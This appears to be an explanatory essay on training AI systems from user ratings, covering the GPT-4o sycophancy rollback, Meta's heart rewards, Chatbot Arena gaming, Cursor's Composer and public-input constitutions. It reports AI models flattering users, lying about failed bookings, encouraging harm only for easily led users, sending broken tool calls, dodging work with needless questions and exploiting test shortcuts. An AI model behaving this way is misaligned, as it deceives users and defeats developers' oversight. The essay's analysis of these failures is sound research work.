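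The trial was a weaker check than it seemed because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of rating it had just used to train the model. A model that has learned to earn thumbs up should do well in such a trial even if its answers are no better. Only the expert testers had the job of noticing things the metrics didn't measure.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B test results looked good. It would also give hands-on testing more weight, announce even subtle updates, and in some cases let volunteers try a new model early. In its first explanation, it had said it would put more weight on users' long-term satisfaction and let people choose between several default personalities. Offering a choice of personalities makes sense where people differ in taste, but it won't protect someone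 who would choose a flattering one.

### What OpenAI blamed, and what others suspected

OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In May it gave a more complicated account, saying the update had combined changes involving user feedback, newer data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT recall earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

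OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause. It's also unclear how new the use of these ratings was. In April the company described thumbs up and down as an ordinary part of shaping its models, and in May it said the update had introduced an additional reward based on them. Both statements can be true if OpenAI used the ratings differently for earlier models, but it didn't explain this.

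People outside OpenAI offered other explanations. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed to a change in the system prompt as a possible cause, whereas OpenAI mentioned the system prompt only as part of the fix. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a claim by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, that flattery was trained in deliberately after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. That would make sycophancy a product decision as well as an accident of training. But this is one person's account, and OpenAI's explanations do not confirm it.

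### How a rating can outweigh accuracy

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that she is about to quit her job and spend her savings on a shop that sells only umbrellas. The chatbot can reply frankly, with some sums about rent and dry summers, or it can praise her courage. One reward model scores the accuracy of the frank reply at 0.9 and the flattering one at 0.6. Another predicts a 50% chance of a thumbs up for the frank reply and a 90% chance for the flattering one. The total reward is

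accuracy + w × chance of a thumbs up

where w is the weight that the developers give to ratings.

| Weight on ratings (w) | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Frank |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.05 | Frank |
| 0.75 | 1.275 | 1.275 | Neither |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.50 | Flattering |

The frank reply scores 0.3 higher on accuracy and 0.4 lower on ratings, so the flattering reply earns the higher total reward once w is above 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The accuracy reward has the same weight as before, but it no longer decides the outcome.

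By the same arithmetic, several changes that look harmless can add up. With w at 0.5, the frank reply still leads by 0.10. Suppose another team adds a reward for replies that fit what the chatbot remembers about the user, and this favours the flattering reply by 0.15. If the developers test that change without the ratings, the frank reply leads by 0.15. With both changes, it trails by 0.05.

Training can turn even a lead of 0.05 into a large change in behaviour. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. With the standard penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(reward / k), where k is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the original model flattered the umbrella seller 10% of the time, the trained model will do so 23% of the time with k at 0.05, and 94% with k at 0.01.

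Timing makes this worse because she rates the reply as soon as she reads it, perhaps a year before the shop fails. She is unlikely to go back and change her thumbs up.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta has published a more detailed experiment on the same kind of reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn more "love" reactions, the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets one.

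The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts were correlated with people coming back. When the share of hearts in a person's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that she was still using the chatbot in her second week were 8% higher. The same increase in the share of thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds. These correlations don't show that getting people to give more hearts would make them stay.

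The team trained a reward model on a million messages, 100,000 of which had received a heart, to predict whether a message would get one. They first tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot that nobody had trained to earn hearts. Each version's average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts was a very good predictor of the change in hearts when real users tried that version, with a correlation of 0.95.

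They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, as judged by reward models trained on paid annotators' choices, and differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from the public.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts, against baseline | Helpfulness score, against baseline | Replies containing "bye" |
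|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues say they raised hearts by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score and lower safety scores. Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase adds only about 280 per million replies. The gain for the moderate version is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%.

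The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. At the usual rate, that is still only about 2 in 1,000. The reward model picked up this pattern, and the policy learned to exploit it. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

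Replies also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data hardly helped with the refusals, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward.

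The experiment shows that a modest weight on popularity can lower the quality of a model's answers, at least as paid annotators would judge it, while more users say they love the answers. It didn't measure sycophancy, so it can't show that hearts made the chatbot endorse bad ideas.

### Flattering only the people who fall for it

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually reveal a lot about themselves, and the chatbot can use this to infer what they will reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) examines what happens when only a few users reward harmful answers.

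The experiment used language models in place of real users. One model played the chatbot, and others played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in most of the tests. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the process.

In one scenario, the chatbot had to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down if the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it often claimed to have made the booking, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario, users asked for support with plans such as drinking or stealing, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because users rewarded it for doing so.

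The researchers then made this last scenario more realistic by having only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to give sound advice to almost everybody and harmful encouragement to the 2%. It could identify them from a description of each user's character, which suggested either that the user was easily led or that she made her own decisions. The result held when the description no longer said that a user was gullible.

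Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 20 give a thumbs up only to encouragement and the other 980 only to sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. One that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it prefers gets all 1,000. The votes of the 980 don't protect the other 20, because the 980 never rate the conversations where the harm happens.

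Ordinary tests can easily miss this. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% of such users scored about the same as the original model. The results of a trial that averages everyone's ratings would also look good, because both groups are pleased.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even at 75% of the data, these did little to stop the harmful encouragement, although they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Second, they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot switched from lying to steering people away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

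The importance of this result depends on whether real people behave like the simulated ones, and the researchers concede that some of their scenarios are unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users probably does reward harmful answers, and that this is enough to produce the effect. That seems plausible, but a real minority would be less consistent, its members would be harder to recognise, and real users would rate only a small share of the replies. The experiment shows that this kind of targeting can emerge from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in products.

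Wen and colleagues found that paid judges can also be fooled when they check answers and programs. But a model usually has no information about the paid judge who will score its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on judges in general. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about the person rating it, so it could also learn tricks that work on particular users.

### What flattery does to people

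The harm would be limited if people saw through the flattery or ignored it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether they do in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026).

The researchers first compared how often 11 language models and humans endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the human rate was 39%, and the models' average was 48% higher. This appears to mean 48 percentage points, because the researchers' chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. For 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature, the models'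 endorsement rate was 47%.

These rates leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For the harmful acts, only 1,432 of a typical model's replies took a clear position, so a 47% rate means the model clearly endorsed the act in roughly one reply out of ten, which is still troubling.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. The affirming chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

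| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who received affirmation with people who received criticism. In the live chat, a 10% drop was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted some fault in messages to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

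People nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher for quality and trusted their source more. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. They often described the flattering model as objective or fair. Knowing that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement, and a neutral tone made no difference either.

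The experiments have no neutral condition because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The differences could therefore come partly from criticism making people humbler, as well as from flattery making them more stubborn. The researchers measured people's intentions just after the conversation, not whether they later made up with anybody. In the live chats, the researchers had only one side of each story, so some participants may have been in the right.

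None of this weakens the finding that matters most for training, which is that people gave better ratings to the replies that left them less willing to apologise. A developer who rewards high ratings will get more of those replies. The Decoder describes a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude and found some that had undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. Users had at first rated such conversations positively.

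### Competing for votes on Chatbot Arena

Developers also feel pressure to please users when they compete for a ranking. On Chatbot Arena, the source of some of the votes in Wen and colleagues' study, visitors ask their own questions and vote on the answers without knowing which models wrote them. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn these votes into a public ranking. Companies advertise a high rank, so the votes can influence how they train a model even if they never use the votes as a reward.

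In early April 2025, a few weeks before the GPT-4o update, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on a leaderboard ranked by user votes. This puzzled users, who didn't find it better than some of the models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely explanation is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", that it hadn't released to the public.

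Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Companies could test versions without publishing the scores, then release only the one that did best. Google had tested ten between January and March, and the researchers found no academic laboratory that had tested any.

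A company with many entries gains partly from luck. Researchers showed this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of this size is expected by chance. If a company submitted 27 equally good versions with that margin of error, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. The same effect makes a policy drift towards the behaviours its reward model overrates.

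Some of the gain is legitimate, because finding the best of several versions is a good use of a test. Two different versions the team entered scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. But "best" here means most popular with this site's voters. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better.

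Singh and colleagues also trained models on data from the site. Raising the share of this data from zero to 70% increased the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the models improved little on other tasks. They may simply have learned to handle the kinds of questions that visitors ask, so the gain isn't evidence of flattery, but it shows that a developer can climb the ranking without making a model much better in general. Developers also had unequal access to the data. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared about 30%.

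The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the site, and that they began the study after noticing that Cohere's model appeared there less often than its rivals. They also report inconsistent simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The experiment with two identical copies doesn't depend on those figures.

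The site's operator, now called Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that it had had rules for testing unreleased models since March 2024, and that it would state explicitly that every company may test several versions and mark clearly which models it had retired. It also argued that the bias from picking the best score disappears quickly. This is a reasonable answer about luck, since new votes on the chosen version will correct a lucky score. But if a company has tuned a model to voters' tastes, more votes will only confirm that they like it.

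*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, arguing that such rankings measure how persuasive a model is to typical users, not how well it performs in long, consequential tasks. That seems too sweeping, because voters who know the answer to their own question can tell whether the model got it right, and Meta's paid raters mostly agreed with the public's likes and dislikes of BlenderBot 3. The criticism is stronger for questions whose answers voters can't check.

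### What users know that paid judges don't

Ratings can do this much damage, but relying on paid judges alone also has a drawback. Paid judges follow a handbook, and its writers had to guess what users would want. Han and colleagues argue that real users have more varied goals and values than such judges, so the usual training satisfies the researchers' idea of a good answer. Hearts were especially common in conversations where people wanted companionship, recommendations or help with personal writing.

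OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that one of the biggest lessons of the failed update was how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. A company won't discover this kind of change by paying judges to compare answers to a fixed set of prompts.

Users also have information that a judge can't get from a transcript. Someone who asked for a cake recipe knows whether the cake rose, and someone who asked for help with a letter to her sister knows what her sister is like. Users' ratings cost nothing to collect and keep arriving as their needs change. The ratings are most useful when users can see whether the answer worked, and least useful when the answer mainly makes them feel better about themselves.

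Developers can keep this information while limiting the damage by using ratings to find problems. A thumbs down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI notes, so developers can read those conversations and look for the cause. This creates less pressure to flatter than rewarding every thumbs up. The pressure returns if the company picks whichever version gets the fewest complaints, because choosing between versions is also a form of training.

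Popularity could also count only when an answer is good enough by other standards. Han and colleagues suggest this for future work, with a high helpfulness score as the condition. In the umbrella example, ratings might count only for replies with an accuracy of at least 0.8. With w at 1, the frank reply would still score 1.40, but the flattering one would drop from 1.50 to 0.60. This approach depends on scoring accuracy correctly. A model can check a claim about rent against the facts, but there is no similar way to check whether a user was right to stop speaking to her brother.

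### Whether sycophancy has fallen

The *Science* paper came out in March 2026, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already reported very similar rates for 11 models in a preprint the previous October. According to The Decoder, the models in the published study included GPT-5, which OpenAI released after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. Sycophancy was therefore still common across the industry some months after the incident, although an average over 11 models doesn't show whether OpenAI's newer model was better than its older one.

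The study covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether sycophancy has risen or fallen since. OpenAI's promise to test for it before each release is a reason to expect some improvement in its own models, but the company gave no scores in either of its explanations. To answer the question convincingly, someone would have to run the same 11,587 prompts on successive models and publish the results for each.

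Even a clear fall in sycophancy on those prompts would leave some doubt, because they include no history between the user and the chatbot. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained behaved badly only with users it identified as a particular kind of person. To find that sort of sycophancy, testers would have to ask the same question from many users' accounts, each with different stored memories, and compare the answers.

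## A coding agent retrained on its users every few hours: Cursor's Composer

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its coding agent, Composer, on how users react to the code it writes. Programmers usually try the code the same day, then keep it, rewrite it or complain, whereas someone who takes a chatbot's advice may not find out for months whether it was good. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release a newly trained version as often as every five hours.

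Coding agents normally train in simulations, where they work on a copy of a software project and a program scores the result. Jackson and colleagues point out that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. The simulated computer is imperfect too. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model sometimes detects that its environment is fake and tries tricks to earn a better reward. Training on real work avoids both problems.

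### The five-hour loop

Each cycle has six stages:

1. Cursor gives the current version of Composer to people who use "Auto", the setting that lets Cursor choose a model for them.
2. The editor records how they respond to the agent's work.
3. Cursor's software turns these records, which run to billions of tokens, into rewards.
4. Training adjusts all the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
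5. The new version takes a set of automatic tests, including CursorBench, Cursor's own coding benchmark.
6. If it does not do significantly worse on them, Cursor releases it and starts again.

Retraining every few hours keeps the training data close to the agent's current behavior. Suppose the agent omits needed error handling in 20% of its edits, and one update cuts this to 5%. If Cursor kept training on the old complaints, each update would push for more error handling as if the rate were still 20%. The agent might end up wrapping every line in error checks, and the old data would contain no complaints about this because the old version never did it.

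Researchers call data on-policy if it comes from the version of the model they are training. Jackson and colleagues say that with older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The Pong agent that played endless rallies had a similar problem, because its judges had stopped comparing clips. Each update needs many reactions, because even fresh ones are noisy. For example, a programmer may delete good code because she has changed her mind.

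Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13% less often, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, and nobody outside the company has replicated them. Cursor gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error, and doesn't say how long an edit must stay in the code to count. If users had been keeping 80% of edits and the increase is relative, they would now keep about 81.8%.

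The rewards probably draw on the same kinds of reaction that the test measured, so the test is a weak check on code quality. Similarly, OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o was a weak check on the quality of its answers. Faster replies may also have made Cursor's users more forgiving.

Cursor may have changed the training loop since March. In April, SpaceX announced plans to buy the company, and Cursor's home page now lists Grok but not Composer under "Models".

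### Broken tool calls

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Each call has to follow a fixed format, and Cursor originally threw out any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to send broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns −1. If Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task, an attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken call earns neither a reward nor a penalty, which is better. With a chance of success p, an attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, so a broken call is better whenever p is below 50%.

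Cursor discarded the examples with broken calls, so they taught the agent nothing directly. The agent could still learn to make such calls because it was penalized for other kinds of failure. Each penalty made those failures less likely and shifted probability to the agent's other possible actions. Broken calls never drew a penalty, so their share could keep growing.

Now suppose Composer gets 50 easy tasks, with a 90% chance of success, and 50 hard ones with a 20% chance.

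| Composer's behaviour | Tasks completed | Examples left for training | Average reward in those examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries everything | 55 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Breaks its calls on the hard tasks | 45 | 50 | 0.80 |

Users get ten fewer completed tasks, but the average reward is eight times as high. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, an honest attempt earns more on average whenever it has any chance of success. Breaking all 50 hard tasks would then lower the average reward to −0.10.

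### Questions that put off the work

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, Composer could always increase its reward by asking more questions, and the share of replies with edits began to fall sharply.

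Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if she rejects it, while a question earns 0. The table compares three situations. In the last one, a hard bug, the user's answer doesn't help, so an agent that asks never makes an edit.

| Situation | Chance she keeps the edit | Chance after an answer | Edit at once | Ask first, questions free | Ask first, question costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
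| Clear request | 90% | 92% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Ambiguous request | 40% | 70% | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Hard bug | 40% | 40% | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.30 |

When there is no penalty for asking questions, the agent does better by asking in all three cases. With a penalty of 0.3, it does better by asking only when the request is ambiguous. If the penalty were below 0.2, the agent would still ask questions to avoid the hard bug, and if it were above 0.6, the agent would guess at ambiguous requests instead of asking.

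Jackson and colleagues say only that they modified the reward function and that the behaviour then stabilised. I made up the penalty to illustrate the arithmetic. But any fix has to set how often the agent should interrupt people, and programmers will disagree about that.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people with work to do will object, so each attempted hack, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report".

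This is a good argument about faults that users notice quickly. If the agent edits the wrong file or the program won't start, the user will probably undo the change or complain within the hour, and Cursor can train the next version on that feedback.

However, a complaint helps only if it reaches the reward or an engineer. In both of Cursor's examples, the reward left out what users would have objected to. People who got a broken tool call or another pointless question were presumably annoyed, but the agent still earned a better reward. Cursor says it caught the excess questions through monitoring, so the "bug report" in that case was a drop in a metric the company tracked.

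Developers can catch cheating in simulations as well. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops language models at the Chinese company Alibaba, trained a coding model to fix real bugs and rewarded it for passing tests. On average across three benchmarks, 28.57% of its attempts passed with the help of a suspected shortcut, such as looking up the original fix. The researchers then had a program inspect everything the model did during training and penalise such shortcuts. The share of attempts that passed with a suspected shortcut fell to 0.56%, while the share of tasks solved without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same program decided what counted as a shortcut, so the figures don't account for any it missed.

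Real users are much less help with hidden bugs. Suppose the agent can write a login page quickly, which leaves a security hole one time in ten, or carefully, which leaves one only one time in 50. If users keep the quick version slightly more often because it is shorter, training will favour it. Somebody may find the hole six months later, but by then Cursor could have released about 870 newer versions. This is a realistic worry because the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted many wrong programs.

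People also keep code that they know isn't very good. A programmer with a deadline may accept a clumsy edit because it works for now, and the editor will record it as a success. A better judge of code might accept it too, since the programmer already knows the edit is clumsy.

### What other developers extract from users

Companies can learn from more than whether users keep an edit. Other projects from 2026 have used users' replies, the code they end up with and their purchases.

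The Qwen Team started with written replies from 125,528 work sessions in which senior engineers at its own company used a coding assistant. A language model labelled each reply as positive, negative or neutral about the preceding work, and had to quote the words that justified the label. A reply such as "no, revert it" is negative, and so is repeating a request in different words. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers mostly went straight on to the next task, much as Cobot's users may have stopped rewarding it once it did what they liked.

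The team decided against training a reward model on these labels, because it expected the agent to exploit the model's mistakes. Its alternative, Span-KTO, uses the labels directly. A span is everything the agent did in response to one request. For each span, the method calculates

r = log(probability under the model in training) − log(probability under the original model)

and compares r with a running average over all spans. Training pushes r above the average for work that users approved of and below it for work they rejected. The push weakens as r gets further from the average. The model just imitates the neutral spans.

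On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Span-KTO solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for a model that imitated everything in the sessions. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Giving rejected work less weight was less reliable. Across three benchmarks, a weight of 0.8 raised the average score from 41.8% to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1% and ignoring rejected work altogether lowered it to 37.2%, presumably because a failed attempt still contains many sensible steps.

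Programs graded most of these tests, so the gains reflect more than learning to please engineers. But the feedback came from senior engineers, who could tell good code from bad, so the same result may not hold with users who can't read code.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used the code that people finally left in place to train a tool from the Chinese company Tencent that suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. The system records the text on either side of the programmer's cursor and waits until she moves to another file or changes that text. The code then between the two sides is her own version of what the tool was trying to suggest. A language model trims it to the length of a single suggestion, and the tool's model is trained to imitate the result. Like other corrections, this gives the tool's model much more information than a rejection would.

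Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The comparison is between months, so other changes to the product may have contributed. The researchers also trained the tool to suggest nothing in some cases, and withholding uncertain suggestions can raise the acceptance rate. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the share of all code that the tool wrote also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%.

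Dong and colleagues worry that the final code may be a temporary "compromise" instead of the best solution. Their filters also give less weight to edits that a language model rates as improbable. That removes large pasted blocks, but it could also reduce the influence of a programmer with an unusual but good style.

Purchases seem like clearer feedback. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records from a shopping assistant on the Chinese site JD.com. Their method, LOFA, first rewards the model for ranking the product the customer bought near the top of its list, with a reward of 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and about 0.29 for tenth. Then a copy of the model that can see the customer's next remark reassesses the model's earlier reply word by word, and the model learns to match those assessments without seeing the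 remark.

After training on purchases, the model ranked the bought product first in 41.1% of test sessions, up from 26.8%. Adding the remarks brought this to 42.1%. The remarks helped more with customers' objections. Purchases alone raised the share of objections the new replies resolved from 54.7% to 56.8%, and both together raised it to 60.2%. These results come from stored records, and another language model judged the replies, so they don't show that live customers would buy more or be happier.

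One of the published successes illustrates the danger. A customer wanted only clothes that could arrive the same day, and the original assistant offered sets marked for next-day delivery. The retrained model promised delivery within 30 minutes, and the judge marked the problem as solved. But two of the model's three suggestions appear to be sets the original assistant had listed for next-day delivery, and the customer would have found this out only after paying.

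### When learning from users makes an agent worse

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when an agent learns from reactions like these every night. The experiments followed 127 simulated "lives" of small language models, some lasting a year. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. In most experiments, the task was to buy products in a simulated shop.

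When the judge was given the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. The score rose and then fell when the model judged its own work. Five models that judged themselves with the help of users' comments peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 but ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp then tried a separate judge, a small model that read only the user's request and reaction. One version mistook polite disappointment for praise. In one case, the assistant bought nothing, the customer thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the top score. Three of the five models trained with this judge collapsed after the first night and never recovered.

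The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored the reaction if not. Four of its five models stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of the work they learned from was successful. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, and Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

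The last experiment used customer service tasks in which the customer couldn't see whether the agent had changed the booking or order correctly. The judge read people's thanks accurately, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. After learning from the judge's verdicts, the larger of the two models completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Learning from true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, partly because most of its successes came from one type of task and it got worse at the others.

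These models were tiny, their users were simulated, and in the shop the models mostly learned to finish a purchase. Composer learns from far larger batches, so one misread thank-you is very unlikely to ruin it. But large batches only cancel out errors that differ between users. If most users can't see a kind of fault, adding more users will reinforce the same mistake. Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and mixing in verified outcomes where they exist.

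### Oversight at this speed

Nobody can read billions of tokens in five hours, so people have to rely on tests and charts. Automatic tests catch only the problems someone thought to test for. Expert testers sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update that the tests had missed, but testers have little time to form an impression of an agent that changes several times a day.

Slow changes are also easy to miss. At full speed, Cursor would release about 34 versions a week. If each were 0.1% worse than the last, no single test would be likely to detect the drop, but after a week the agent would be more than 3% worse. Comparing every version with a fixed one from a month earlier would help, as would having people test one version a day. But a company that can replace a model in hours can presumably also withdraw a bad one quickly.

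Users can find out that they may be training the agent. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train its models on people's code, prompts and actions in the editor if they turn off Privacy Mode. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found the same rule on 9 September 2026. Its *Cursor Privacy Policy* page quotes the policy, which lists explicit agreement as one of the grounds for using people's inputs in training. But users who have agreed to this in general may not realize, while deleting a line, that the deletion may count against the agent, whereas Cobot's users gave explicit feedback by typing "reward" or "punish".

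Some users also have more influence than others. Equal Experts' *Cursor*, a guide to the product as it was in 2025, reports that Privacy Mode was automatic for business accounts, while individuals had to switch it on. If that still holds, individual programmers shape Composer more than large companies, though both get the same agent. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, similar to Cobot's separate policies. Teams with different habits would then no longer push one model towards conflicting behaviour.

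Longer tasks will make all of this harder. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and hear from people every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names tasks that would take a person hours as a goal for later versions. An agent that works for six hours may finish after Cursor has replaced the version that started the job, so its data would come from an outdated version. The user will also have seen fewer of the steps.

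A single judgment on six hours of work doesn't show which step was wrong. Cursor says this problem grew as Composer's attempts lengthened to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) describes a method Cursor added for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, to correct individual mistakes. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, Cursor inserts a short reminder of the available tools at that point, then trains the agent to act as it would have with the reminder. This makes the feedback precise again, but Cursor chooses which mistakes to correct and writes the hints, so users have less say in how the agent works.

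## Letting the public write an AI system's principles, and the problem of combining what people want

Programmers who use Cursor steer its agent through edits they make for other reasons. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked people directly how an AI system should behave. They invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), and trained a language model on the resulting rules.

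### From a thousand opinions to a constitution

The project used Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic had published the year before. A language model reads two answers to the same prompt and judges which one better fits a "constitution", a list of written principles. A reward model then learns from these judgements, as it would from those of paid judges. The method appealed to the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) because written principles offer a direct way to steer a model.

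In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the 1,002 participants roughly matched the adult US population in age, gender, income and region. The recruitment company's tools didn't allow matching by race. The researchers also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. At the time, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the population. The researchers assumed this wouldn't bias the results much but had no way to check.

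Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and each participant had to cast 30 votes before writing a new one. People submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything a constitution couldn't put into effect, which left 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the chatbot had no means of reporting anything. That was a fair technical reason, but it also removed from the vote a question on which people might well have disagreed.

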